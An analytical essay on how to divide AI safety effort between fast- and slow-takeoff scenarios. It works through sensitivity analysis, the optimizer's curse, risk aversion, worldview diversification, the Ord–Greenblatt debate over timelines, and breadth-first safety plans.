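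The value rows use the 29% and 54% by which Forethought's two authors rated a future with automated AI research in 2035 above one with it in 2027. Those figures concern arrival dates and appear here only to show that an equally large disagreement over takeoff speed would move 14 to 22 units.

### What a wrong split costs

The recommended split (middle column) varies much more across the table than the value of following the original recommendation (last column). In 14 of the 16 rows with changed inputs, someone who followed the original recommendation would still get more than 90% of the best gain.

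Because the marginal values are equal at the best split, the loss from choosing a different split grows only with roughly the square of the error. In the running example, a split that is 10 units off in either direction loses about 0.6% of the gain, and one that is 20 units off loses 2–2.5%.

A decision-maker in this position would gain more from increasing effort or making it more productive than from refining the split. Moving from an even split to the best one raises the chance of success by 0.03 percentage points. Adding ten units of effort, or making the existing 100 units 10% more productive, raises it by about 0.26 percentage points.

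Models of spending over time show a similar pattern. The Center on Long-Term Risk's recommended spending rates vary widely, but in most cases the best schedule is only 5–15% better than spending just the interest on the funder's savings. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) also found little gain from adjusting the plan to small changes in timelines.

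In some models, choosing the wrong split loses much more value. The next table compares three simple plans in the running example, in versions of it with unequal transfer, and in the earlier S-curve example, where the two scenarios are equally likely and nobody else works on either.

| Model | Even split | All fast | All slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 99% | 92% | 62% |
| 60% of fast-targeted work transfers, 20% of slow-targeted | 93% | 100% | 73% |
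| All fast-targeted work transfers, no slow-targeted work does | 82% | 100% | 40% |
| S-curve, 100 units | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| S-curve, 200 units | 100% | 51% | 51% |

(Each figure is a share of the best gain in that model.)

With one-way transfer, the best plan is a corner solution. The marginal values are unequal there, so moving even the first unit of effort away from it noticeably lowers expected value. The S-curve rows show that a modeller who suspects a threshold also can't assume that a roughly sensible split is good enough.

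### Which uncertainties change the average

Being unsure of an input doesn't always affect the best split. Howard's *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988) considers someone who is unsure what probability to assign to an event, such as the failure of a nuclear power plant. If they must decide without learning more, they should use the mean of the probabilities they consider possible. Howard notes that people sometimes mistakenly suggest the median instead.

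If a funder thinks the chance of fast takeoff is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the mean is 30%, so the best split is 61–39, the same as for someone certain of 30%. Averaging the best allocations for 10% and 50% (7 and 100 units) would wrongly give 53.5 units.

The uncertainty does matter if the funder can learn more before committing the money. If they could find out whether 10% or 50% was right, their expected gain would rise from 4.19 percentage points to 4.91. If they could find out which takeoff scenario was coming, it would rise to 6.46. Howard proves that knowing the outcome is always worth at least as much as knowing the right probability.

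The mean is also enough for the value of success and for tractability, provided they are independent of the other inputs. It is not enough for other work, because the modeller has to average 1 ÷ total work. This function is convex, so it rises more when total work falls by a given amount than it drops when total work increases by the same amount. Uncertainty about other work therefore raises the expected value of extra effort in that scenario.

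If other work on slow takeoff is equally likely to be 50 or 250 units, its mean is still 150, but the best amount to aim at fast takeoff drops from 61 units to 46. Similar uncertainty about other work on fast takeoff has less effect. If that work is equally likely to be 5 or 35 units, the best amount rises only from 61 to 63, because the decision-maker's own effort makes up most of the total either way.

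### Ratios of expectations

Published models often report how many times more valuable work on one scenario is than work on another. Averaging that ratio over uncertain inputs can mislead. Cotton-Barratt warns in a footnote that what matters is "the ratio of expectations, not the expectation of the ratio".

Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In the first, a unit of work is worth 4 if aimed at fast takeoff and 1 if aimed at slow. In the second, the values are reversed. Each kind of work is worth 2.5 on average, so they are equally good. But the ratio of fast to slow is 4 in one case and 0.25 in the other, which averages to 2.1. The ratio of slow to fast also averages 2.1, so averaging the ratios makes each kind of work look about twice as good as the other.

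The same problem affects Cotton-Barratt's own 3.3-fold advantage for work on early AI. The calculation sets the ratio of later to early resources at 10, the median of five estimates, rather than using a ratio of expectations.

We can find the ratio of expectations by treating the five estimates as equally likely. If the early total is known and only the later one is uncertain, the correct factor is about 4.6, and the advantage of early work falls from 3.3 to 1.5. If only the early total is uncertain, the factor is 13.3 and the advantage rises to 4.4. The first assumption seems more accurate, since the later total includes decades of work by people who had not yet entered the field. Early work stays ahead in both cases, but a modest change in another input could reverse its lead.

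### Break-even analysis

A modeller can also calculate the value at which an input would change the decision. This break-even value is useful when people can't agree on a figure for the input but most agree on whether it is above or below break-even. Forethought used this method to calculate how much more someone would have to reduce takeover risk in 2027 than in 2035 to make 2027 the better target.

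Suppose a decision-maker in the running example must put all 100 units into one scenario. Fast takeoff is the better choice on the original figures. The table shows the value each input would need for slow takeoff to be equally good.

| Input | Original figure | Break-even figure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of fast takeoff | 30% | 22% |
| Other work on slow takeoff | 150 | 87 |
| Other work on fast takeoff | 20 | 44 |
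| Value of success in slow takeoff, relative to fast | 1 | 1.5 |

Lifland estimates the chance of fast takeoff at 30% or 60%, depending on the cut-off. Both estimates are above 22%, so the choice of cut-off would not change this decision if other work stayed the same. It would change the decision of someone free to divide the money, because they should put all of it toward fast takeoff if the chance is above 44%.

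Break-even figures don't show how likely an input is to pass its break-even point, or what happens when several inputs change together. If the probability of fast takeoff is 27%, other work on slow takeoff is 120 units, and success there is worth 1.15 times as much, slow takeoff becomes the better choice, although each input has moved less than half the distance to its break-even figure.

### Joint simulation

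To see the combined effect, a modeller can give every input a range, draw a value for each at random, solve for the best split, and repeat this thousands of times. A small version needs no random draws. Take three equally likely values for each of three inputs in the running example:

- a probability of fast takeoff of 20%, 30% or 40%
- other work on slow takeoff of 75, 150 or 300 units
- a value of success in slow takeoff of two-thirds, one or one and a half times its value in fast takeoff.

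Across the 27 combinations, the best amount to aim at fast takeoff ranges from 8 units to all 100, and the middle half of the results lie between about 38 and 95. In six combinations, the best amount is all 100.

That spread shows how little the model narrows down the ideal split. The decision-maker still has to pick one split before knowing which combination of inputs is true, so they should choose the one with the highest average gain across all 27. That split gives about 55 units to fast takeoff and 45 to slow, whereas the 27 best splits give fast takeoff an average of 62. On average, the 55–45 split achieves 94% of the gain that someone who knew the true inputs could achieve, and it never achieves less than about 80%.

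A simulation can look more authoritative than it is, because the ranges are guesses too and a modeller who draws each input separately assumes the inputs are unrelated. It is also hard to tell from the output which input is responsible for a result, so a simulation works best alongside a table that shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

### Missing scenarios and linked inputs

Varying the inputs can't reveal a scenario that the modeller left out. Cotton-Barratt omitted the possibility that human-level AI takes more than 70 years, reasoning that present work would probably matter less in that case. The omission doesn't affect a comparison of the two remaining scenarios, because the ratio between them stays the same, but it can distort how a budget is divided.

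Suppose the running example has overlooked a third scenario with a 10% probability and only 5 units of other work, and the other two probabilities shrink in proportion. The best plan is then 54 units for fast takeoff, 23 for slow and 23 for the overlooked scenario. The 61–39 split gets 85% of the best gain, and this 15% loss is larger than the loss in all but two rows of the first table. Changing the original inputs would not have revealed it.

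Varying one input at a time also misses the links between inputs. Forethought expects takeoff speed, other work and China's influence all to change with the arrival date, so changing only the date produces a scenario that Forethought does not expect.

The direction of the link also matters. Suppose a funder is undecided whether the chance of fast takeoff is 10% or 50%, and whether other work on slow takeoff amounts to 50 or 250 units. If the two questions are unrelated, the best amount to aim at fast takeoff is 46 units.

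But slow takeoff might be very likely because AI is hard to improve. People may then never become alarmed, and other work may stay low. If the 10% chance of fast takeoff always goes with 50 units of other work, the best amount is 41. Or slow takeoff might be likely because worried governments are enforcing it, and those governments would probably pay for a lot of safety work too. If the 10% chance goes with 250 units, the best amount is 53. The averages of both inputs are the same in all three cases.

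Testing with different numbers, however extensive, can also miss a mistake in the equations, such as the units error that Trammell found in Cook and Corlouer's spending model.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to come first if the analyst has overestimated it.

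*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) gives an example with three options that each have a true value of zero. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2.

The problem shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* fixes an error in the original simulation.

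| Gap between the options' true values, in standard deviations of the error | Average overestimate, as first published | Average overestimate, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

A model with two takeoff scenarios has only two marginal values to compare, which limits the curse. If the scenarios are equally valuable and the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Errors that raise both estimates, such as too much optimism about safety research in general, weaken the curse, but errors in probability strengthen it, because anyone who overestimates the chance of fast takeoff must underestimate the chance of slow takeoff. In the extreme case of equal and opposite errors, the average overestimate is 0.80 standard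 deviations.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior guess, meaning what the analyst would have expected before doing the analysis:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior guess

α = 1 ÷ [1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²]

The blogger titotal tested this on simulated charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. All 30 came from the same distribution of true effects, but the estimates for half of them, the "speculative" ones, had errors four times as large as those for the rest. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and was usually the wrong choice. The formula gave the speculative estimates a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.8. The adjusted ranking favoured a well-evidenced charity 90% of the time and was right in about three-quarters of cases.

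Muehlhauser applies the argument to AI by imagining an analyst who tells Holden Karnofsky, then of GiveWell, that reducing existential risk from AI has astronomical expected value. He concludes that some scepticism would be justified, and that the way to be sceptical is to combine the analysis with a suitable prior. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons of charities also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option, so declining to build a model does not avoid the problem.

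The natural prior is that work on each takeoff scenario is about equally valuable. If a model's errors are typically as large as the true differences between scenarios, α is 0.5, and an estimated advantage of 3.3 shrinks to about 1.8. (The calculation uses logarithms because the estimate is a ratio.) If the errors are twice as large, the advantage shrinks to about 1.3. The ranking stays the same, but the case for concentrating effort becomes much weaker.

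The adjustment can change the ranking when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter in the forum discussion of Coverage Critic's essay worried about this for AI safety research, whose value is much less certain than the short-term benefits of giving people cash. The estimate for slow takeoff is probably less reliable than the one for fast takeoff, because it depends on how society would react over several years, whereas much of the work that would matter in a fast takeoff already exists. A surprisingly high estimate for slow takeoff therefore deserves a larger discount.

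α is hard to choose because nobody can observe the true values. The analyst has to guess both spreads, and a bad guess could make the estimates worse. According to titotal, this is partly why GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse; GiveWell also believes its close scrutiny of charities already reduces the problem. It does discount weak evidence case by case, for example by multiplying the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13. Takeoff modellers have no experiments to base such a discount on, but they can calculate how small α would have to be before their advice changed.

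### A checklist for published models

- Do the scenarios differ in takeoff speed, arrival date or both, and what are the cut-offs?
- Which futures do the scenarios leave out, and would anyone else be preparing for them?
- Does the advice suit one donor, a large funder or the whole field?
- What happens to the best split under a square-root curve, and under an S-curve?
- Did the modeller average 1 ÷ total work, or only the total?
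- How much work transfers in each direction?
- Which inputs would change together, and did the modeller vary them together?
- Do the published figures multiply out correctly, and does the result stay the same when the units change?
- How much better is the recommended split than an even one, and is that more than the likely error in the estimates?

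## Whether to spread effort more than the calculation says

The calculation often favours a lopsided plan. In the running example, it assigns 61 of the 100 units to fast takeoff, the less likely scenario, and implies that most individual donors should focus on only one scenario. Many people would rather spread their effort more evenly. They might give four reasons that the basic formula leaves out: they dislike risk, they distrust the model, they hope to learn more before committing, and they differ in what they are good at.

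### Aversion to risk

Someone who puts all their effort into preparing for a fast takeoff may achieve nothing if takeoff turns out to be slow. Wanting to avoid this is risk aversion about one's own impact. It differs from risk aversion about the world's outcome, which means wanting to avoid the worst futures no matter whose work prevents them.

Economists represent risk aversion by giving each further improvement less weight than the one before. Suppose the decision-maker in the running example measures impact as the rise in the chance of success in whichever scenario happens, and values it by its square root, so four times the impact counts as only twice as good. Their best split then moves from 61–39 to 35–65. This puts more effort into the more likely scenario but lowers the expected gain by about 4.5%.

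Spreading effort so that one donor can help in both scenarios is hard to justify to the people whose future is at stake. They gain nothing from knowing that the same donor helped in both, and the 35–65 split gives them a lower chance of a good future. The field can also cover both scenarios without any single donor doing so, if some donors fund only work on fast takeoff and others only work on slow takeoff.

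The measure of impact is also odd. If people either solve the safety problem or fail to, one donor's work either makes the difference or has no effect. When success is equally valuable in both scenarios, the 61–39 split gives the highest chance of making the difference, 4.19%. A donor who wants to make the difference should choose that split however much they dislike risk.

For the same reason, risk aversion over the world's outcome changes nothing if success is equally good at both takeoff speeds and failure equally bad, but it matters if the outcomes differ. Suppose failure leaves the future worth 0 after a fast takeoff and 40 after a slow one, while success makes it worth 100 and 140. Success adds 100 either way, so the basic formula still gives a 61–39 split. If we model risk aversion by taking the square root of each value, success adds 10 in a fast takeoff (√100 − √0) but only 5.5 in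 a slow one (√140 − √40), and the best split becomes 98–2. Risk aversion makes the best split more concentrated here because it gives extra weight to preventing the worst outcome, failure after a fast takeoff.

Many people would reject the square root itself. It makes a good life count for less when the future already contains many others, even though that life is worth just as much to the person living it.

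Fear of regret can also push people towards spreading. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours podcast, recorded July 2026), Ord lists 14 common mistakes, including choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that maximises impact. People imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI arrives and makes years of their work obsolete, but that feeling wouldn't mean they had chosen badly given what they knew.

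In the running example, the split that minimises the largest possible regret is 68–32, which falls at most 2.3 percentage points short of the best choice in hindsight, whichever scenario happens. This is close to the split with the highest expected value, but only by luck, because minimising the largest regret ignores probabilities. If the chance of fast takeoff were 5% instead of 30%, the method would still give 68–32, but that split would achieve little more than half the best gain.

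### Distrust of the model

A modeller who doubts their model can give several models some credence, average the expected value of each split across them, and choose the split with the highest average. That split may still put all the effort into one scenario, so doubt about the model isn't automatically a reason to spread effort.

Averaging doesn't work when the models have no common unit of value. Suppose a funder is undecided between two views. On the first, success is equally valuable in both scenarios, and on the second, it is worth four times as much in a slow takeoff. If success in a fast takeoff has the same value on both views, then on average success in a slow takeoff is worth 2.5 times as much, and the best split of the 100 units is about 20–80. If success in a slow takeoff has the same value on both views instead, the same averaging makes it worth only 1.6 times as much as success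 in a fast takeoff, and the best split is 37–63. The views themselves may not determine which value is the same on both.

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the funder now called Coefficient Giving, proposed worldview diversification as a way around such problems. A worldview here is a set of connected beliefs and values, for example about how much future generations or animals matter. A funder who finds several worldviews highly plausible gives substantial resources to each, instead of giving everything to the one that scores best on a single scale.

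In the example, the funder could let an advocate of each view direct 50 of the 100 units. The first advocate wants 61 units to go to fast takeoff, so they put all 50 of theirs there. The second wants 6 units to go to fast takeoff, so they put all 50 of theirs into slow takeoff. The resulting 50–50 split achieves 99% of the best possible gain on the first view and 82% on the second, and nobody has to find a common unit of value for the two views.

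However, the result depends on how the funder counts worldviews. If the funder counted two versions of the second view separately and gave each a third of the money, two-thirds would go to slow takeoff.

Worldview diversification also suits disagreements about values better than disagreements about facts. The speed of takeoff is a factual question, and a funder can give each answer a probability. A funder who treated "fast" and "slow" as two worldviews with equal budgets would split the money evenly whether the chance of fast takeoff was 10% or 90%. In Karnofsky's scheme, most work on AI risk fell under a single worldview, which gives great weight to the long-run future. A funder would therefore use the ordinary calculation to divide that worldview's budget between takeoff scenarios.

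### Learning and keeping options open

Karnofsky also saw a practical benefit in working in several areas, since a funder that does so builds up knowledge and staff it can use if its views change. The basic calculation leaves out this benefit.

Early projects in a neglected scenario can be worth funding for what they teach, even if their direct effect looks small. Suppose extra work on slow takeoff is equally likely to be 50% more or 50% less productive than the running example assumes. A study that showed which is true before the funder committed any money would be worth about 8 of the 100 units.

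A decision-maker could also hold some effort back until they know how fast takeoff is. They could then spend it on the scenario that happens, but late effort is usually less useful. As with a project that targets neither scenario, holding back a unit at the best split is worthwhile only if the percentages of its usefulness that it keeps in the two scenarios add up to more than 100%. A unit that keeps 10% in a two-month takeoff and 80% in a ten-year one falls just short, at 90%.

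In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord doubts that waiting will help. He argues that people are very unlikely to resolve their uncertainty about when AI will transform the world until it is already happening, when only the bluntest responses will be available.

Later events only partly support his view. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of his team, had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. After reading the assessment, Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, all forecast that such AI would probably arrive in 2027. So people can learn a good deal before it arrives.

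But they did not learn enough to agree. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Later that month, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%.

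Takeoff speed is even harder to learn in time, since the clearest evidence comes from takeoff itself. A funder may find out that takeoff is fast with only weeks left, whereas they will know that it is slow after a year or two, with years left to act. A reserve is therefore mostly useful in a slow takeoff. Someone who keeps money back to stay flexible should count most of it as aimed at slow takeoff, and may need to aim more of their current spending at fast takeoff.

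### Specialisation

Because people differ in their skills, the field can cover several scenarios while each person concentrates on one. Suppose the 100 units in the running example are the work of 100 people. Fifty are fully productive on fast takeoff and half as productive on slow, and the other fifty are the reverse. If everyone divides their time the same way, they can raise the overall chance of success by at most 3.5 percentage points. If each person works only on the scenario that suits them, the gain is 4.2 points, about 19% more.

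Career stage matters as well as skill. In May 2026, Benjamin Todd told Zershaaneh Qureshi of the 80,000 Hours podcast that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. He considered scenarios ranging from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. A senior government official can use their influence now, while a new graduate may need years to gain any.

Specialisation enters the calculation as a difference in productivity, so it leads to an even spread only if the field's skills are evenly spread. If 90 of the 100 people were better suited to fast takeoff, all 90 should still work on it, because without retraining they would achieve less by switching. The shortage of slow-takeoff work would matter for hiring instead, since one more slow-takeoff specialist would be worth about 1.6 times as much as one more fast-takeoff specialist. Someone therefore has to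 track how the whole field divides its effort, because people who choose only by personal fit will reproduce the field's existing mix of skills.

### Ord's case for a portfolio

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord mainly argues that people should hold a wide probability distribution over timelines, rather than short or long ones. He forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

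Ord has two reasons for such a wide spread. The first is that well-informed people disagree, and nobody can be confident enough in their own view to dismiss the rest. The second is that many of those people are very unsure themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord divides this forecast by American presidential term, giving 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Planning only for the next term because it is the most likely would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

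The interview compares the problem with a volcano near a town. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others think it will take ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case of an early eruption. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, though these would take too long to build to help in an early eruption. If officials planned only for the date they preferred, they would neglect either the evacuation plan or the earthworks.

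Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for AI arriving early. He suspects AI safety professionals do too much, since they already hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. They could be undervaluing work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. One reader of Ord's essay disagreed that the field is hedging well, arguing that it puts a lot of effort into research that needs time and little into gaining more time.

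Ord's example of slow work is a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He had come to think there was no longer time to write another one. But he thinks the chance of transformative AI within five years is only about one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were certain to be enough time. It is therefore a better choice than a project that takes effect immediately if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good (1 ÷ 0.8) if there is time.

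Ord acknowledges that this overstates the case for the book, because safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later. If that greater neglect made immediate work three times as valuable, the book would have to do 3.75 times as much good. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for timelines.

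In the interview he allows for a larger loss, saying that the risk of AI arriving too soon might reduce the expected value of a project this long by between a fifth and a half. A person with a rare opportunity to do 10 or 100 times as much good should accept that loss. One of his examples of growth over time is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income. He and Will MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Such successes show how much slow projects can achieve, but not how often they succeed. Estimates of benefits far in the future are also among the least reliable, so they should be discounted more to correct for the optimizer's curse.

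Ord wants governments and the safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each period in which AI might plausibly arrive, while individuals specialise rather than hedge. He thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points, including what he took to be the main one, but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. "Most people" could also mean most of the field's labour, weighted by quality.

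He first argues that extra work has more leverage if AI arrives early. Early scenarios are more neglected, and work is easier to aim at them because less will have changed by then. They are also riskier, and he thinks most kinds of work achieve more in riskier worlds, though he says this depends on his views about risk and which work is best. Finally, people tend to think more practically about the near future. Forethought doubts that early scenarios have more leverage overall.

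He also thinks early arrival is quite likely, with perhaps a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within 5. Giving more weight to other experts would widen his distribution and make its median later, but he doesn't think this makes much difference. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%, and warned that his guesses were not very stable.

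His last argument is that work aimed at short timelines would probably still help fairly well, and do little harm, if AI takes longer. He thinks work aimed at long timelines would help less if AI comes soon.

The counterargument he takes most seriously is that a large share of effort should go to improving how the future goes if people avoid catastrophe, and that this work has more leverage if AI arrives later. He accepts neither claim but is very unsure.

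### The dispute in the formula

Both men accept that the date is very uncertain, that early scenarios are more neglected, and that the world is least prepared for them. Ord also grants that work on short timelines is more concrete. They differ on the other inputs.

| Input | Ord | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within five years | About 20%, for transformative AI | 50%, for full automation of AI research |
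| What extra work can achieve if AI comes late | For the right person, 10 or 100 times as much as short-term work | Usually less than if AI comes early |
| Transfer from early-targeted work to late arrival | Limited, because the world may have changed a great deal | Fairly good |

The probabilities are further apart than the real disagreement, since full automation of AI research could come well before AI that transforms the world.

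To see which differences matter, let q be the probability that AI arrives early, and L the leverage in each scenario. The transfer fractions are again a, from early-targeted work to late arrival, and b, from late-targeted work to early arrival. Early-targeted work is the better choice if

L(early) ÷ L(late) > [(1 − q) ÷ q] × [(1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)]

The table gives the right-hand side, which is how many times more leverage early scenarios need. The second row uses the invented transfer figures from the earlier example because neither Ord nor Greenblatt gives any.

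| | q = 20% (Ord) | q = 50% (Greenblatt) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal transfer in both directions, or none | 4 | 1 |
| 60% of early-targeted work transfers, 20% of late-targeted | 2 | 0.5 |

Multiplier roughly estimated that work is three times as effective in the earliest scenarios as in the next ones. If so, early-targeted work has the higher expected value on Greenblatt's probability with either set of transfer figures, but on Ord's probability only if transfer runs mostly one way. Someone who shares Ord's timelines could therefore reach Greenblatt's conclusion by accepting Greenblatt's view of transfer. To switch to late-targeted work, someone with Greenblatt's timelines would have to believe that late scenarios have at least as much leverage as early ones, or at least twice as much if transfer runs mostly one way.

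These thresholds apply to one more unit of effort. For the field as a whole, with logarithmic returns, no transfer and equal tractability and value, total work should be split in proportion to the probabilities, with a fifth going to early scenarios on Ord's figure and half on Greenblatt's. If tractability were twice as high in early scenarios, those shares would rise to a third and two-thirds. Greenblatt's 50% is therefore not enough to support "Most people should target short timelines" without a further assumption, such as higher tractability or one-way transfer. With Greenblatt's 50% and doubled tractability, a third of the work would still go to late scenarios, so the field would still have the kind of portfolio Ord wants.

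The two also disagree less about exceptional people than about typical ones. A five-year project keeps about half its value under Greenblatt's probabilities, so it has to do twice as much good as an immediate one to match it, compared with 1.25 times under Ord's. A project that would do ten times as much good is better under both, even if neglectedness makes immediate work three times as valuable. For someone whose options are all about equally good, immediate work is better under both.

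More recent forecasts differ just as much on the probability. Patel reports that Erdil, at 20%, and Kokotajlo, at a little over 50%, agreed that the difference was not huge, since either figure is alarming enough to demand a plan. But the difference is large when dividing effort. Without one-way transfer, early scenarios would need four times the leverage of later ones on Erdil's figure, and no advantage on Kokotajlo's.

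Ord and Greenblatt both discuss arrival dates, and only some of their arguments apply to takeoff speed. A fast takeoff is more neglected than a slow one for much the same reason that an early arrival is more neglected than a late one. But Greenblatt's point that work is easier to aim at a world like today's doesn't apply, because a fast takeoff could begin in 2040, when the world may be very different. The book's deadline depends on both arrival date and takeoff speed, since a slow takeoff could give the book several more years to have an effect.

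Evidence can also change estimates of timing and takeoff speed by different amounts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. A modeller using these findings should raise the probability of early arrival more than the probability of fast takeoff.

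### Breadth-first plans

Ord's portfolio covers different dates, and the 2026 essay *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* calls for similar variety in the conditions that plans depend on. A depth-first plan is a chain of steps that each work only if some condition holds, so one false condition can ruin the whole plan. A breadth-first plan includes several actions that depend on different conditions, so some still work when others fail.

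The essay's main example is Google's April 2025 safety plan, which it rates as the best from any leading AI company. The essay lists eight conditions that the plan needs. Two concern the speed of progress: capabilities must not make unexpectedly large jumps, and there must be enough time to work out protections once stronger capabilities appear. The plan also needs tests that can reveal dangerous abilities, and Google must devote enough computing power to safety. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold would be only 43%.

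Parts of the plan already prepare for more than one outcome. Google intends to train its models not to pursue harmful goals, and also to limit the damage if a model pursues them anyway. The essay calls for more of this at every level, especially the top, where the main branches of a plan cover the most probability. It recommends putting more effort into the routes whose conditions are most likely to all be met.

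Spreading effort across several routes helps more when the routes fail for different reasons. Suppose three routes each have a 40% chance of success.

| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent | 78% |
| All need one shared condition with a 50% chance; given that, each succeeds independently 80% of the time | 50% |
| All succeed or fail together | 40% |

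Spreading effort across several plans loses most of its benefit if they all depend on the same condition, such as having enough time. Training safer models, monitoring them and using them for safety research could all fail together if takeoff lasted only a few weeks. One reader of the essay thought that no plan would help in the extreme case, where a 16-hour training run produces a vastly superhuman AI without warning. Mowshowitz wants every plan to have a fallback in case AI takes longer than expected, but has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

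Routes are more plausibly independent when they rely on different people and different kinds of facts. For example, the success of a technical method depends mainly on how AI systems behave, while a government agreement to halt development depends mainly on politics. Even these two routes are linked, because an alarming accident could increase both safety research and support for a halt. Routes can also interfere with each other, for instance if a campaign against AI companies makes them less willing to share their models with safety researchers.

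Two plans made for different takeoff speeds can have a higher chance that at least one works than two independent plans. Suppose fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, and a plan designed for each works 60% of the time at its own speed and never at the other. Each plan then has a 30% chance of working overall. Because the two plans never both work, the chance that one of them does is 60%, compared with 51% for two independent plans that each have a 30% chance. The essay suggests that governments should require AI companies to have separate plans for different takeoff speeds.

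Spreading effort can still lower the chance of success when the budget is small. For example, a single scenario might have two routes, each with an independent 50% chance of being impossible and otherwise following the S-curve from the earlier example. With 200 units, dividing the effort equally gives a 74% chance that at least one route succeeds, compared with 50% for putting everything into one. With only 100 units, dividing it gives 7%, compared with 49%, because neither route gets enough work to have much chance.
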